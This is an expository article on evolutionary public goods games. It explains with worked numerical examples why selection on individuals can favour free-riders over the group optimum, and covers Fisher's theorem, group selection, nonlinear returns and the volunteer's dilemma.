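# Group welfare and individual fitness in evolutionary public goods games: when does evolution select what is best for the group?

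## What is a public goods game, and how does selection act on it?

A public goods game is a mathematical model of a situation in which each member of a group can contribute to something that benefits the whole group, including members who contributed nothing. Economists run it in laboratories to study how people contribute to things like street lighting and clean air. Biologists apply it to bacteria, yeast and animals that hunt together. In the evolutionary version, individuals inherit or copy their strategies rather than choosing them deliberately, and strategies with higher payoffs leave more copies. A group does better when more of its members contribute, but within the group, those who don't contribute do better than those who do. Selection among individuals can therefore lead a whole population to an outcome that is worse for all its members.

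*Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) describes a microbial colony in which some cells release a fast-spreading chemical that helps every cell nearby. Making the chemical uses energy, but cells that make none still benefit. In yeast, the chemical can be invertase, an enzyme that breaks down sucrose. Cells that release the chemical are contributors, and those that only benefit are free-riders; much of the literature calls them cooperators and defectors.

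The idea has roots in both economics and biology. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act on a shared interest, even if they all agree on the goal, unless someone coerces them or offers a separate reward for helping. A year later the biologist George Williams, in his book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, warned against assuming that traits evolved for the benefits they bring to others. Worms' guts, for example, improve the soil but evolved to feed the worms. Sober and Wilson (2011), in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, disagree with Williams about group selection but accept the rule they draw from his book, that adaptation at a given level requires selection at that level. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the problem its best-known image, "the tragedy of the commons", in which herders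 each add animals to a shared pasture until they ruin it. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price applied game theory to animal fights. They showed that selection on individuals could explain why dangerous fighting is rare, which biologists had often attributed to the good of the species. Where others retaliate, an animal that escalates too readily is more likely to get hurt.

### The linear game

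In a public goods game, each of n players contributes either an amount c or nothing. The total is multiplied by a factor r, called the synergy factor, and all n players share the result equally. If k players contribute, a free-rider, who contributes nothing, receives rkc/n. A contributor receives the same share minus its contribution, or rkc/n − c.

The game poses a dilemma when r lies between 1 and n. Because r is above 1, members of a group earn (r − 1)c each if all contribute and nothing if all free-ride. Because r is below n, a contributor gets back only r/n of what it puts in. With n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are as follows.

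| Contributors in the group (k) | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each free-rider | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.0 | – | 10 |

A player who contributes 1 gets 0.6 back, a net loss of 0.4, and each of the other four players gains 0.6. The group as a whole gains 2. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, note that the linear game amounts to a set of such donations between pairs of players, at least in a population where anyone may meet anyone.

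In a linear public goods game, the return rises in proportion to the number of contributors. Real public goods are seldom linear. Hauert and McAvoy quote Marco Archetti and István Scheuring's judgement that nobody has reported a linear public good outside experiments designed to include one. The linear game is a useful baseline because it is easy to calculate and clearly shows the conflict between individual and group interests.

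### From payoff to fitness

A payoff table can model evolution only when payoffs are linked to the number of copies each strategy leaves. For people, it is awkward to put money and injury on one scale. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, argued that animals raise no such difficulty in principle, because everything that happens to an animal in a contest can be measured by its effect on reproduction. Fitness here is the rate at which a strategy is reproduced or copied, and it is assumed to rise with payoff.

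Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, distinguish a genetic reading from a cultural one. In the genetic reading, genes encode the strategy. A standard model is the Moran process, in which one individual reproduces at each step, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual, so the population size stays constant. In the cultural reading, individuals imitate each other. One player compares its payoff with that of another player chosen at random and copies that player's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the other player's payoff minus its own and β is the strength of selection.

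Suppose a contributor earning 0.2 compares itself with a free-rider earning 1.2, as in the row for two contributors. If β is 1, it switches to free-riding with a probability of 73%. If β is 0.01, the probability is 50.25%, almost a coin toss. Players also sometimes copy a strategy that earns less than their own, but less often than one that earns more.

**Weak selection**, the coin-toss end of that range, assumes that game payoffs change reproduction or copying only slightly. Fitness is then approximately 1 + β × payoff, so a payoff of 2 with β = 0.01 raises fitness from 1 to 1.02. The biological argument for this assumption is that many things besides one game affect how well an organism does. Researchers also use it because many problems have exact solutions only in this limit.

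### How a strategy spreads

The simplest models assume a well-mixed population, where groups form at random and every strategy meets the same mix of partners. If the population is also very large, random fluctuations average out and the **replicator equation** describes how each strategy's share changes. A strategy's share x grows at the rate x × (its average payoff − the population's average payoff). When half the population contributes in the running case, contributors earn 0.8 on average, free-riders earn 1.2 and the population average is 1.0. The contributors' share therefore changes at a rate of 0.5 × (0.8 − 1.0) = −0.1 per unit of time.

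Other payoffs can produce other patterns. Traulsen and Hauert list four cases for two strategies: one strategy takes over from any starting point, the winner depends on the starting shares, the two settle into a stable mixture, or neither has any advantage.

An **evolutionarily stable strategy** (ESS) is a strategy that, once common, no rare alternative can invade. Free-riding is an ESS in the running case because everyone in a population of free-riders earns 0, while a lone contributor earns −0.4. Maynard Smith's definition also covers ties. If a newcomer does as well against the common strategy as that strategy does against itself, the common strategy must do better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself. Some games have more than one ESS, and where the population ends up then depends on its starting composition. Some games with three or more strategies have none.

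A player with a **mixed strategy** contributes with some probability instead of always or never. A population in which everyone contributes with probability one half has the same average payoff, 1.0, as one split evenly between pure contributors and pure free-riders, if both are large and well mixed, because the number of contributors in groups of five has the same distribution in each. But in the split population, selection is already increasing the share of free-riders, whereas in the mixed-strategy population everyone has the same expected payoff, so selection changes nothing until a mutant with a different probability appears.

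Real populations are finite, so a strategy can spread by luck or vanish despite an advantage. The **fixation probability** is the chance that the descendants of a single mutant, or its imitators, take over a population of N. If payoffs make no difference, this probability is 1/N, because each of the N individuals is equally likely to be the one whose strategy takes over. Like many other theorists, Wang and Su (2026) say in *Public goods games on any population structure* that selection favours contributors when a single mutant contributor's fixation probability exceeds 1/N.

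The running case makes the arithmetic concrete. Let N = 100, with players imitating by the rule above and β = 0.01. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, give a formula for the payoff gap in a finite population, and here a contributor trails a free-rider by 0.424. (In a very large population the gap is 0.4. The difference arises because no player can be its own partner, so a free-rider has one more contributor among its possible partners than a contributor has.) At every step the number of contributors is more likely to fall by one than to rise by one, by a ratio γ = e^(0.01 × 0.424), about 1.0043. Traulsen and Hauert's general formula then reduces to

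fixation probability = 1/(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹⁹),

or about 0.80%. That is below the neutral 1%, so selection opposes contributors, though not by much. A lone free-rider among contributors has a chance of 1.22%. Raise β to 1 and the contributor's chance collapses to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Selection points the same way at both strengths, but a contributor that succeeds fairly often in one population will in practice never succeed in the other.

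The 1/N benchmark is low. In a population of 100, a mutant contributor with a fixation probability of 1.1% exceeds it but still disappears about 99 times in 100.

### Welfare and the group optimum

Measuring how well the players are doing requires adding up their payoffs, which none of these tools does. **Group welfare** is the total or average payoff of a group's members, net of all costs, including the cost of punishment or anything else that keeps contributions up. In the linear game the total is k(r − 1)c, which gives the last column of the table. **Population welfare** is the same quantity across all groups.

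The **group optimum** is the composition or strategy that gives the highest group welfare. In the running case it is five contributors out of five, but it need not be full contribution. If three contributors already supplied all the good that a group could use, a fourth would only add a cost. Sober and Wilson use the same phrase for the trait frequency that would evolve if selection acted only between groups. Their definition predicts the result of a process, whereas the one used here compares payoffs, but the two usually pick out the same state for a trait that costs its bearer and helps the group.

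Maynard Smith's 1974 paper gives an early worked example of an ESS that is far from the group optimum. Two animals display at each other over a prize worth v. The first to give up loses, and time spent displaying reduces both animals' payoffs. The ESS is a mixed strategy in which each animal draws its giving-up time at random from an exponential distribution with mean v, measured in the same units as the prize. The contest ends at the shorter of the two times, which averages v/2. Each animal wins the prize half the time and loses an average of v/2 to displaying, so its expected payoff is zero. If both gave up after very short random times, one of them would still get the prize and the average payoff would be close to v/2. Maynard Smith noted that this would be best for the group but is not the ESS.

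What is best for one group can also be bad for the population of groups. Olson's examples of organisations that serve their members' common interest include cartels, whose firms gain from higher prices at their customers' expense. A biological equivalent would be a group whose five members each spend 1 unit of energy on a raid that takes a total of 8 units of food from a neighbouring group. The raiders are 3 better off, but the two groups together are 5 worse off. This conflict does not arise in the linear game, because a group's contributions affect no one outside it. Population welfare is therefore highest when every group is at its own optimum, which gives an average payoff of 2 per player in the running case.

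Whether contributors spread is therefore a separate question from whether the population ends near its highest attainable payoff. The replicator equation, the ESS and the fixation probability help answer the first question, but the second takes a further calculation. If mutations in the earlier population of 100 under weak selection are so rare that each mutant either takes over or dies out before the next one appears, the population alternates between all contributors and all free-riders. The formula in Nguyen and colleagues gives the share of time when everyone contributes as 0.80/(0.80 + 1.22), or about 40%. Selection opposes contributors, yet the long-run average payoff is about 0.8 out of a possible 2.

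The opposite mismatch matters more, because researchers have spent decades looking for mechanisms that make contributors spread, and many of those mechanisms use up some of the players' payoff. If all five players contribute, but only because each also spends 1.5 on policing the others, each is left with 0.5 instead of 2. If each had to spend more than 2 on policing, they would be worse off than a group in which nobody contributed. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, found this kind of mismatch in simple models of a two-player version of the dilemma. Letting players spend payoff to punish free-riders usually raised contributions more than letting them spend it to reward contributors, but total payoff was higher with rewards in most cases. Increasing the effect of each unit spent on punishment usually lowered welfare.

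## Why does the strategy that is best for the group lose to free-riders?

If one of the five contributors in the running case stops contributing, it gains 0.4 and the other four lose 0.6 each, so the group total drops from 10 to 8. In a large well-mixed population, the partners' combined loss of 2.4 does not affect which strategy spreads, because it falls on contributors and free-riders in proportion to their numbers. The average payoffs of the two strategies therefore differ only by the free-rider's gain of 0.4.

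### The result in a large population

Let x be the contributors' share of a very large, well-mixed population. Whatever a player's own strategy, an average of (n − 1)x of its n − 1 partners contribute. The average payoffs are therefore:

- free-rider: rc(n − 1)x/n
- contributor: rc(n − 1)x/n + rc/n − c

The benefit from partners is the same in both lines, so a contributor's payoff differs from a free-rider's by rc/n − c, whatever the mix. In the running case the difference is −0.4, whether contributors make up 99% of the population or 1%. (The gap is constant only because the game is linear. With nonlinear benefits it can depend on the mix and even change sign.)

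The average of the two payoffs, weighted by their shares, is (r − 1)cx, or 2x in the running example. When r is between 1 and n, selection reduces x at every step, so the average payoff also falls.

The replicator equation for this game, dx/dt = −0.4x(1 − x), gives the speed of the decline. The ratio of contributors to free-riders is multiplied by e^(−0.4), or about 0.67, in each unit of time, so it falls from 99 to 1/99 in 2 ln(99)/0.4, or about 23, units of time. Over that period x falls from 0.99 to 0.01 and the average payoff falls from 1.98 to 0.02.

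Starting with more contributors only delays their extinction. In *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks* (2020), a numerical solution of the two-player version starts with 95% cooperators, and they still die out. Contributors also die out when the public good is more productive, unless r reaches n. Raising r from 3 to 4.9 almost doubles what a fully contributing population earns, from 2 to 3.9 per player, but it only slows the contributors' decline by a factor of 20.

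The same conflict arises when players can contribute any fraction of an endowment, as in *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* (Zhang and Perc, 2016). The group does best if everyone contributes everything, but the only Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, is for everyone to contribute nothing. In simulations of 400 players in groups of 20, contributions stayed near zero when players could not respond to what others gave, even though the model also included conflicts between groups. Without such responses, contributions could survive only if selection within groups was weak.

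### Why average fitness can fall

Natural selection raises a population's average fitness when each type has a constant fitness. If one strain of bacteria always divides faster than another, it replaces the slower strain and the average rate of division goes up. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* gives the general result that in an asexual population without mutation, average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, a measure of how much fitness differs between individuals.

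In a public goods game, fitness depends on the mix of strategies in the population. Free-riders are fitter than contributors at every mix, so they take over. But each time a free-rider replaces a contributor, everyone's partners contribute slightly less on average, so the population becomes less productive as free-riders spread.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, separates two claims that biologists often conflate. The first is that a population stops changing only where its average fitness is at a maximum, and the second is that selection always increases its average fitness. Both are false in the linear game, where the average payoff falls steadily until the population settles at 0, the lowest possible average. Birch notes that theorists have known since the 1960s that a stable equilibrium can be a fitness minimum when fitness depends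 on the mix of types in the population.

Maximisation still holds in a weaker sense, because each individual in a population of free-riders does as well as it can given what the others do. Individuals can therefore behave as if they were maximising their own fitness even when the population's average fitness is as low as it can be.

### What Fisher's theorem says

R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", published in 1930, states that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. A variance can't be negative, so the theorem appears to rule out any fall in average fitness.

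Sewall Wright, another founder of population genetics, read Fisher's theorem as a statement about average fitness, and almost everyone else did the same for some forty years. Fisher objected that he had "never, indeed, written about" average fitness in this way. According to Birch, Fisher had constructed an example in 1941 in which average fitness falls. Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, credits George Price and Warren Ewens with recovering what Fisher meant. The theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that comes from shifting gene frequencies, with each gene's effect on fitness held at its current value. A separate term covers changes in those effects.

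The same split works for the running case, with strategies in place of genes:

| Source of change in average payoff | Rate at any x | Rate at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares shift, payoffs held constant | +0.16x(1 − x) | +0.04 |
| Payoffs change because the mix has changed | −0.96x(1 − x) | −0.24 |
| Total | −0.80x(1 − x) | −0.20 |

The first row is Fisher's part. It equals the variance in average payoff between the two strategies, so it is never negative. It is positive here because free-riders, who earn 0.4 more, are becoming more common. The second row is negative because everyone now meets fewer contributors. Its magnitude is r(n − 1)/(n − r) times that of the first row, or 6 times in the running case. This ratio is above 1 for any r between 1 and n, so the loss outweighs the gain in every linear public goods game that poses a dilemma.

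Fisher called the second part "deterioration of the environment", which included changes in the population's other genes as well as in climate and competitors. He expected the two parts to roughly cancel over time, because no population can keep growing or shrinking forever. His argument is about population growth, but the table tracks payoffs. In a model that holds population size constant, each individual leaves one successor on average, whether the average payoff is 2 or 0.

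Biologists and philosophers still disagree about whether Fisher's part is the effect of natural selection. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, compares it to isolating gravity from everything else that determines how a body moves, and sees value in both the partial and the total calculation. Birch rejects the label because selection alters the mix, which in turn changes the effects of genes. His objection is especially strong in the public goods game, where only selection changes the payoffs and so causes the whole decline of 0.20. The dispute doesn't change the prediction. Frank agrees that Fisher's theorem doesn't fully account for how selection changes average fitness, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a population will become better off.

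### Small populations

Contributors do even worse in a small population of N players, where the fact that no player can be its own partner matters more. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, show that the payoff difference becomes

−c × [1 − r(N − n)/(n(N − 1))],

which is again the same at every mix. Contributors earn more than free-riders only if r exceeds n(N − 1)/(N − n). With c = 1 and groups of five, the formula gives these values:

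| Population size (N) | Free-rider's lead when r = 3 | r above which contributors earn more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | none |
| 10 | 0.67 | 9.00 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 6.33 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 5.21 |
| Very large | 0.40 | 5.00 |

In a population of 20, when r is between 5 and 6.33, contributing raises a player's own payoff but selection still opposes it. Suppose r = 6 and everyone contributes. A player that stops contributing saves 1 but gives up a return of 1.2, so it loses 0.2. Its four partners lose 1.2 each, or 4.8 in total, which is an average loss of 0.25 across the other 19 members of the population. The player loses less than its average rival, so it comes out ahead by 0.05. In a population of 1,000, the same 4.8 would reduce the average rival's payoff by less than 0.005, and the player would fall behind.

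Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, generalised the ESS to cover such cases. He called the behaviour "spiteful" because a player following an ESS acts to lower its competitors' payoffs as well as to raise its own, and he showed that the effect is stronger in smaller populations. The behaviour could equally be called selfish if harming rivals leaves more room for the player's own offspring, because the player then has more surviving offspring even though it loses payoff in the game.

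When the group is the whole population, selection never favors contributing, however large r is. Each contribution raises every player's payoff by rc/n, so the only difference it makes between players is the cost c to the contributor. With five players, r = 8 and c = 1, a contributor gains 0.6 from its own contribution, while each of the other four gains 1.6. The contributor is better off than if it had not contributed, but it loses 1 relative to each of the others. Selection here removes contributing even though it is the best strategy for both the individual and the group.

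Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, finds the same effect among firms that copy whichever firms do best. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and producing more lowers the price for every firm in its market. If there are many separate markets, the ESS is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which firms keep a profit margin. If all the firms share one market, a firm can get ahead by overproducing, because this cuts its rivals' profits more than its own, and at the ESS the price falls to cost. This is the worst outcome for the firms but good for their customers, as with Olson's cartels.

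A large population doesn't always prevent this kind of behaviour. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, point out that the standard replicator equation rules out spite, meaning harming oneself to harm another more, and propose a modified version in which selection depends on local outcomes. For example, if players copy only the most successful member of their own group, they are compared only within that group, however large the population is, and a contributor always does worse than the free-riders in it.

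### The "good of the species"

Before biologists worked through calculations like these, many explained animal behaviour by its benefit to the species. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards developed this idea most fully in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962). He argued that territories, dominance hierarchies and communal breeding serve to limit a population's numbers so that it doesn't exhaust its food supply. In a public goods game, an animal that breeds less than it could would be a contributor, because it leaves more food for everyone, and one that breeds as fast as it can would be a free-rider.

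Wynne-Edwards recognised that this restraint needed an explanation beyond ordinary selection among individuals. He proposed that populations without it exhausted their food and died out, while restrained populations survived. But unrestrained breeders increase within a population for as long as it lasts, even if a famine will follow. Extinction can therefore favour restraint only if unrestrained populations disappear faster than unrestrained individuals spread through the restrained ones.

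Maynard Smith replied in *Nature* with *Group Selection and Kin Selection* (1964), which gives a short model of how restraint could evolve. In the model, mice live in haystacks, each founded by a single fertilised female. Her descendants breed there for several generations, then disperse and found new haystacks. Some mice carry a gene for docility and others a gene for aggression. All-docile haystacks produce more mice, but if a haystack's founders carried even one aggressive gene, that gene completely replaces the docile one before the mice leave.

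A mated pair carries four copies of the gene. If half the copies in the population are docile and mating is random, one haystack in 16 starts with only docile copies. For the docile gene to keep its share of the population, each of those haystacks would have to send out 15 times as many mice as each of the others. Even if 90% of the copies were docile, each would have to send out nearly five times as many.

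The model is deliberately simple, and ProSocial World's *Truth and reconciliation for group selection 9* objects to its assumption that the docile gene always disappears from mixed haystacks, which is the greatest possible disadvantage the gene could have there. If the gene merely declined in mixed haystacks, all-docile haystacks would need a smaller advantage to compensate. The criticism weakens the conclusion that group selection must be rare, but selection within haystacks still conflicts with selection between them.

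Maynard Smith introduced the term "kin selection" in the same paper to distinguish W. D. Hamilton's theory of help between relatives from Wynne-Edwards's argument. In an interview for Web of Stories, he recalled a conversation in Oxford with the biologists David Lack, Niko Tinbergen and Arthur Cain. They agreed that Wynne-Edwards's ideas were interesting but false, and that Hamilton's were right.

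In 1966 Williams broadened the criticism in *Adaptation and Natural Selection*. He argued on theoretical grounds that group-level adaptation requires group-level selection, and made the empirical claim that selection between groups is almost always too weak to prevail over selection within them. Most biologists accepted both claims for decades. Apparent restraint also often had a simpler explanation. Lack had argued that birds lay the number of eggs from which they can raise the most surviving young, so a small clutch may not reduce the parents' fitness and need not be a contribution to the group.

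ProSocial World's *Williams' rule and its relevance for positive change efforts* argues that the theoretical point has held up but the empirical claim has not, especially for human culture. Its author was one of the few who defended group selection while it was out of favour, and modern modellers still disagree about how strong competition between groups is. But both sides accept that a trait does not spread just because it benefits the species.

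## Is it always best for the group that everyone contributes?

In the linear game, every contribution adds the same amount to the group's total, so if one contribution is worth making for the group, the group does best when everyone contributes. The benefits of many real public goods level off as more members contribute. Once yeast cells have all the sugar they can absorb, the enzyme from one more contributor is wasted, and a second alarm call adds little to the first. The group may then do best when only some members contribute.

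### When each contribution adds less than the last

*Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas* (Hauert, Michor and colleagues, 2006) adds one number, w, to the linear game. The first contribution adds rc to the group's total benefit, the second adds rcw, the third rcw² and so on, and all n members share the total equally. If w is 1, the game is linear. If w is below 1, each contribution adds less than the one before, which the paper calls discounting. If w is above 1, each adds more, which it calls synergy. Enzymes can produce either effect, because some reactions speed up more than proportionally as the amount of enzyme increases, while others level off.

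The k-th contribution adds rcw^(k−1) and costs c, so the group gains from it if rcw^(k−1) is above c. The contributor gets back only 1/n of the added benefit, and so gains only if rcw^(k−1) is above nc. The table shows the difference for n = 5, r = 6, w = 0.5 and c = 1.

| Contributors (k) | Added by the k-th contribution | Returned to its maker | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each free-rider | Group total, net of costs |
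|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 7.25 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.075 | 1.325 | – | 6.625 |

The group does best with three contributors, when the average payoff is 1.5. A fourth contribution costs 1 and adds only 0.75 to the group's total benefit, so it would leave the group worse off. But only the first contributor gains by contributing. The second and third contributions would also help the group, but the second contributor loses 0.4 and the third loses 0.7.

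### What selection does with such a good

In a large well-mixed population with these payoffs, contributors neither take over nor die out. When contributors are rare, each is usually the only one in its group and earns 0.2, while most free-riders are in groups with no contributor and earn nothing, so contributors spread. As they become common, a contributor gets back less from its own contribution than it puts in, and free-riders do better.

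The balance point follows from the average return on a player's own contribution. Each partner who contributes multiplies that return by w, and each partner who free-rides leaves it unchanged. If a share x of the population contributes, the average multiplier per partner is 1 − (1 − w)x, and there are n − 1 partners. The return covers the cost exactly when

(r/n) × [1 − (1 − w)x]^(n−1) = 1,

which here gives x = 0.089. Only about 9% of the population contributes.

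Contributors can spread even though, in any given group, they earn exactly c less than the free-riders beside them. Hauert and McAvoy point out that this is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses across all groups combined. Here, the groups that produce nothing consist entirely of free-riders, which lowers the free-riders' average payoff.

At the balance point, both types receive a payoff of c(r/n − 1)/(1 − w), or 0.4. The share of contributors that maximizes the average payoff in random groups solves the same equation without the division by n, because the benefit to every member now counts. That share is 72%, and it gives an average payoff of 1.42. The average falls short of 1.5 because not every random group has exactly three contributors. Even universal contribution, which wastes two contributions in every group, gives an average payoff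 of 1.325, more than three times that of the evolved mixture.

So even when the group does best with less than full contribution, selection won't necessarily reach that optimum. It is also unlikely to overshoot it. At a stable mixture of contributors and non-contributors, a contributor gets back from its own contribution just what it gave up to make it. If an extra contribution also helps the contributor's partners on average, the population would still benefit from a few more contributors.

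### Four outcomes, and a fifth

With a constant w, returns either rise or fall steadily, and the outcome depends only on whether the first and last contributions in a group give their contributors a net gain. The first does if r exceeds n, and the last does if rw^(n−1) exceeds n. All the examples below use n = 5 and c = 1.

| Outcome | Condition | Example | Average payoff reached | Highest average payoff in a group |
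|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding wins | Neither r nor rw^(n−1) exceeds n | r = 3, w = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coexistence | r exceeds n, rw^(n−1) does not | r = 6, w = 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Two stable states | rw^(n−1) exceeds n, r does not | r = 3, w = 1.5 | 0 or 6.91 | 6.91 |
| Contribution wins | Both exceed n | r = 6, w = 1 | 5 | 5 |

In the example with two stable states, everyone ends up contributing if more than 27% of the population does so at the start, and otherwise nobody does. Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, credit Motro (1991) with a more general version of these results. Motro allowed any benefit that rises in steps that keep growing or keep shrinking with each added contributor, and compared the cost of contributing with the largest and smallest step.

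Whether full contribution is best for the group does not depend only on which strategies survive selection. With r above 1, the group does best with fewer than n contributors when the last contribution adds less than it costs, that is, when rw^(n−1) is below 1. This can happen when free-riding wins. In the table's first example, two contributors would be best for the group, but selection removes them all. Full contribution can also be best when contributors and free-riders coexist. With r = 6 and w = 0.8, the group does best if all five members contribute, earning 3.03 each, but the population settles at 22% contributors and an average payoff of 1.0.

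Hauert and McAvoy get the same four outcomes from a different curve, in which the synergy factor changes linearly from r₁ with one contributor to rₙ with n. Free-riding is stable if r₁ is below n, and full contribution is stable if 2rₙ − r₁ is above n. Suppose the factor falls from 7 to 3 in groups of five. The group total is then 6, 10, 12, 12 and 10 for one to five contributors. The fifth contribution lowers output from 16 to 15. Selection takes the population to 25% contributors, where the average payoff is 1.25, whereas at 75% it would be 2.25.

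Less regular curves allow more outcomes. Hauert and colleagues note that if each contribution can add any amount, there can be up to n − 1 mixtures at which the two types do equally well. *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) finds a fifth outcome in a model where players cannot know beforehand whether their group will be synergistic or discounting. One of its cases has groups of five, r = 5.1, a 40% chance of w = 1.15 and a 60% chance of w = 0.85. Full contribution is stable, and so is a mixture with about 22% contributors. Working out the payoffs gives 0.87 in the mixture and 4.02 under full contribution. Contributors persist in both states, so we can infer almost nothing about how well the population is doing from their survival.

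### Small populations under weak selection

The balance between contributors and free-riders matters less when chance largely determines which type spreads. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, let the synergy factor depend in any way on the number of contributors in the group. They ask whether, under weak selection and rare mutations, the population spends more time with everyone contributing or with everyone free-riding. The answer depends only on the synergy factor in a group where everyone contributes. If that value exceeds the threshold for r in a linear game of the same size, the population spends more time with everyone contributing, whatever the factor is in groups with fewer contributors.

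This is because the ratio of the two fixation probabilities depends on the contributors' lead, summed across every possible mix of the population. Each contribution to a group, from the first to the last, has equal weight in that sum, so their separate returns add up to the return of a full group. The researchers checked this with an extreme case in which the factor was 1.1 unless all five members contributed. Contributors still prevailed once the factor for a full group passed the threshold.

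In the discounting example, five contributions of 1 produce 11.625, a factor of 2.325, which is well below the threshold of 5.21 for a population of 100. With β = 0.01, the population therefore spends only about 37% of its time with everyone contributing, and the high payoff of a group with three contributors does not affect this share. This calculation no longer applies under strong selection, because a mixture of the two types lasts so long that new mutants arrive before either type takes over.

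### The volunteer's dilemma

Returns fall fastest when one contribution supplies the whole good and all others are wasted. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, used this game to study "diffusion of responsibility", the tendency of bystanders to leave helping to others. Suppose each of five players receives 1 if anyone volunteers, and each volunteer loses 0.2. Nobody knows what the others will do.

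Let q be the probability that a player abstains. A volunteer gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for certain. An abstainer gets 1 unless all four partners abstain too, so it averages 1 − q⁴. These payoffs are equal at the ESS, so q⁴ = 0.2 and q = 0.669, and everyone averages 0.800. If players abstained more often than this, volunteers would do better than abstainers, and if they abstained less often, volunteers would do worse.

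The strategy that would be best if everyone used it is different. When all five abstain with probability q, the average payoff is

1 − q⁵ − 0.2(1 − q).

The first two terms give the chance that somebody volunteers, and the last is the average cost. The expression peaks where 5q⁴ = 0.2, so q⁴ = 0.04 and q = 0.447. Each member then gets 0.872 on average. The group does better still with exactly one volunteer. Four members then get 1 and the volunteer gets 0.8, for an average of 0.96.

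| | Probability of abstaining | Chance that nobody volunteers | Average number of volunteers | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESS | 0.669 | 13.4% | 1.66 | 0.800 |
| Best shared mixed strategy | 0.447 | 1.8% | 2.76 | 0.872 |
| Exactly one volunteer | – | 0 | 1 | 0.960 |

The gap between 0.800 and 0.872 comes from a conflict of interest. In a population using the best shared strategy, a mutant that never volunteers earns 0.96, while one that always volunteers earns 0.8. Selection therefore favours abstaining, at the partners' expense, until the advantage is gone. (The conflict is milder among relatives.)

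The gap between 0.872 and 0.960 comes from a lack of coordination. It would remain even if all five players cared only about the group's average, because each decides independently, without knowing whether it is needed. About four-fifths of the loss is duplicated effort, since an average of 2.76 players volunteer when one would be enough. The rest comes from the occasions when nobody volunteers.

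*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) makes a similar distinction, and treats games like this as a social dilemma combined with a coordination problem. It notes that incentives can remove the reason to shirk but still leave several equally good outcomes, so the players don't know which of them should volunteer.

### Larger groups

The two gaps change in opposite directions as groups grow. The same formulas, again with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.2, give these values:

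| Group size | ESS payoff | Best shared strategy | Exactly one volunteer | Chance that nobody volunteers at the ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 4.0% |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.872 | 0.960 | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.917 | 0.980 | 16.7% |
| 100 | 0.800 | 0.986 | 0.998 | 19.7% |

Nearly all the loss comes from failure to coordinate in pairs, but from conflict of interest in groups of 100, because a large group using the best shared strategy can make sure someone volunteers while each member gives up little payoff on average. The ESS payoff is 0.8 at every group size, which is what a player can guarantee itself by always volunteering. Diekmann saw this as a striking weakness of the equilibrium, because players who rely on each other do no better than if they had all volunteered.

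Removing the duplicated costs helps, but it doesn't remove the effect of group size. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) considers a version in which several players may offer but only one of them has to act. The chance that nobody offers still rises with the number of players. In the example above, it is 1.2% for two players and 4.4% for five. The average payoff with five players is 0.918, which is higher than the best shared strategy gives in the original game, because an offer now has a lower expected cost when others have offered too.

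People in laboratory experiments only partly behave as the theory predicts. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments confirm that individuals volunteer less often in larger groups, but they typically don't find that the group fails more often. The drop in volunteering seems to be too small to cause the predicted harm to the group.

### Thresholds and partial contributions

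Some public goods are produced only if enough players contribute. Suppose that in a group of ten, at least five must contribute 0.1 each for everyone to receive 1. A player's contribution matters only if exactly four of its partners contribute. If contributors are very rare, that almost never happens, so free-riding is stable. But a mixture with 67% contributors is also stable, and its average payoff is 0.859. If every player contributed with the same probability, the highest possible average would be 0.914. A group with exactly five contributors would average 0.95.

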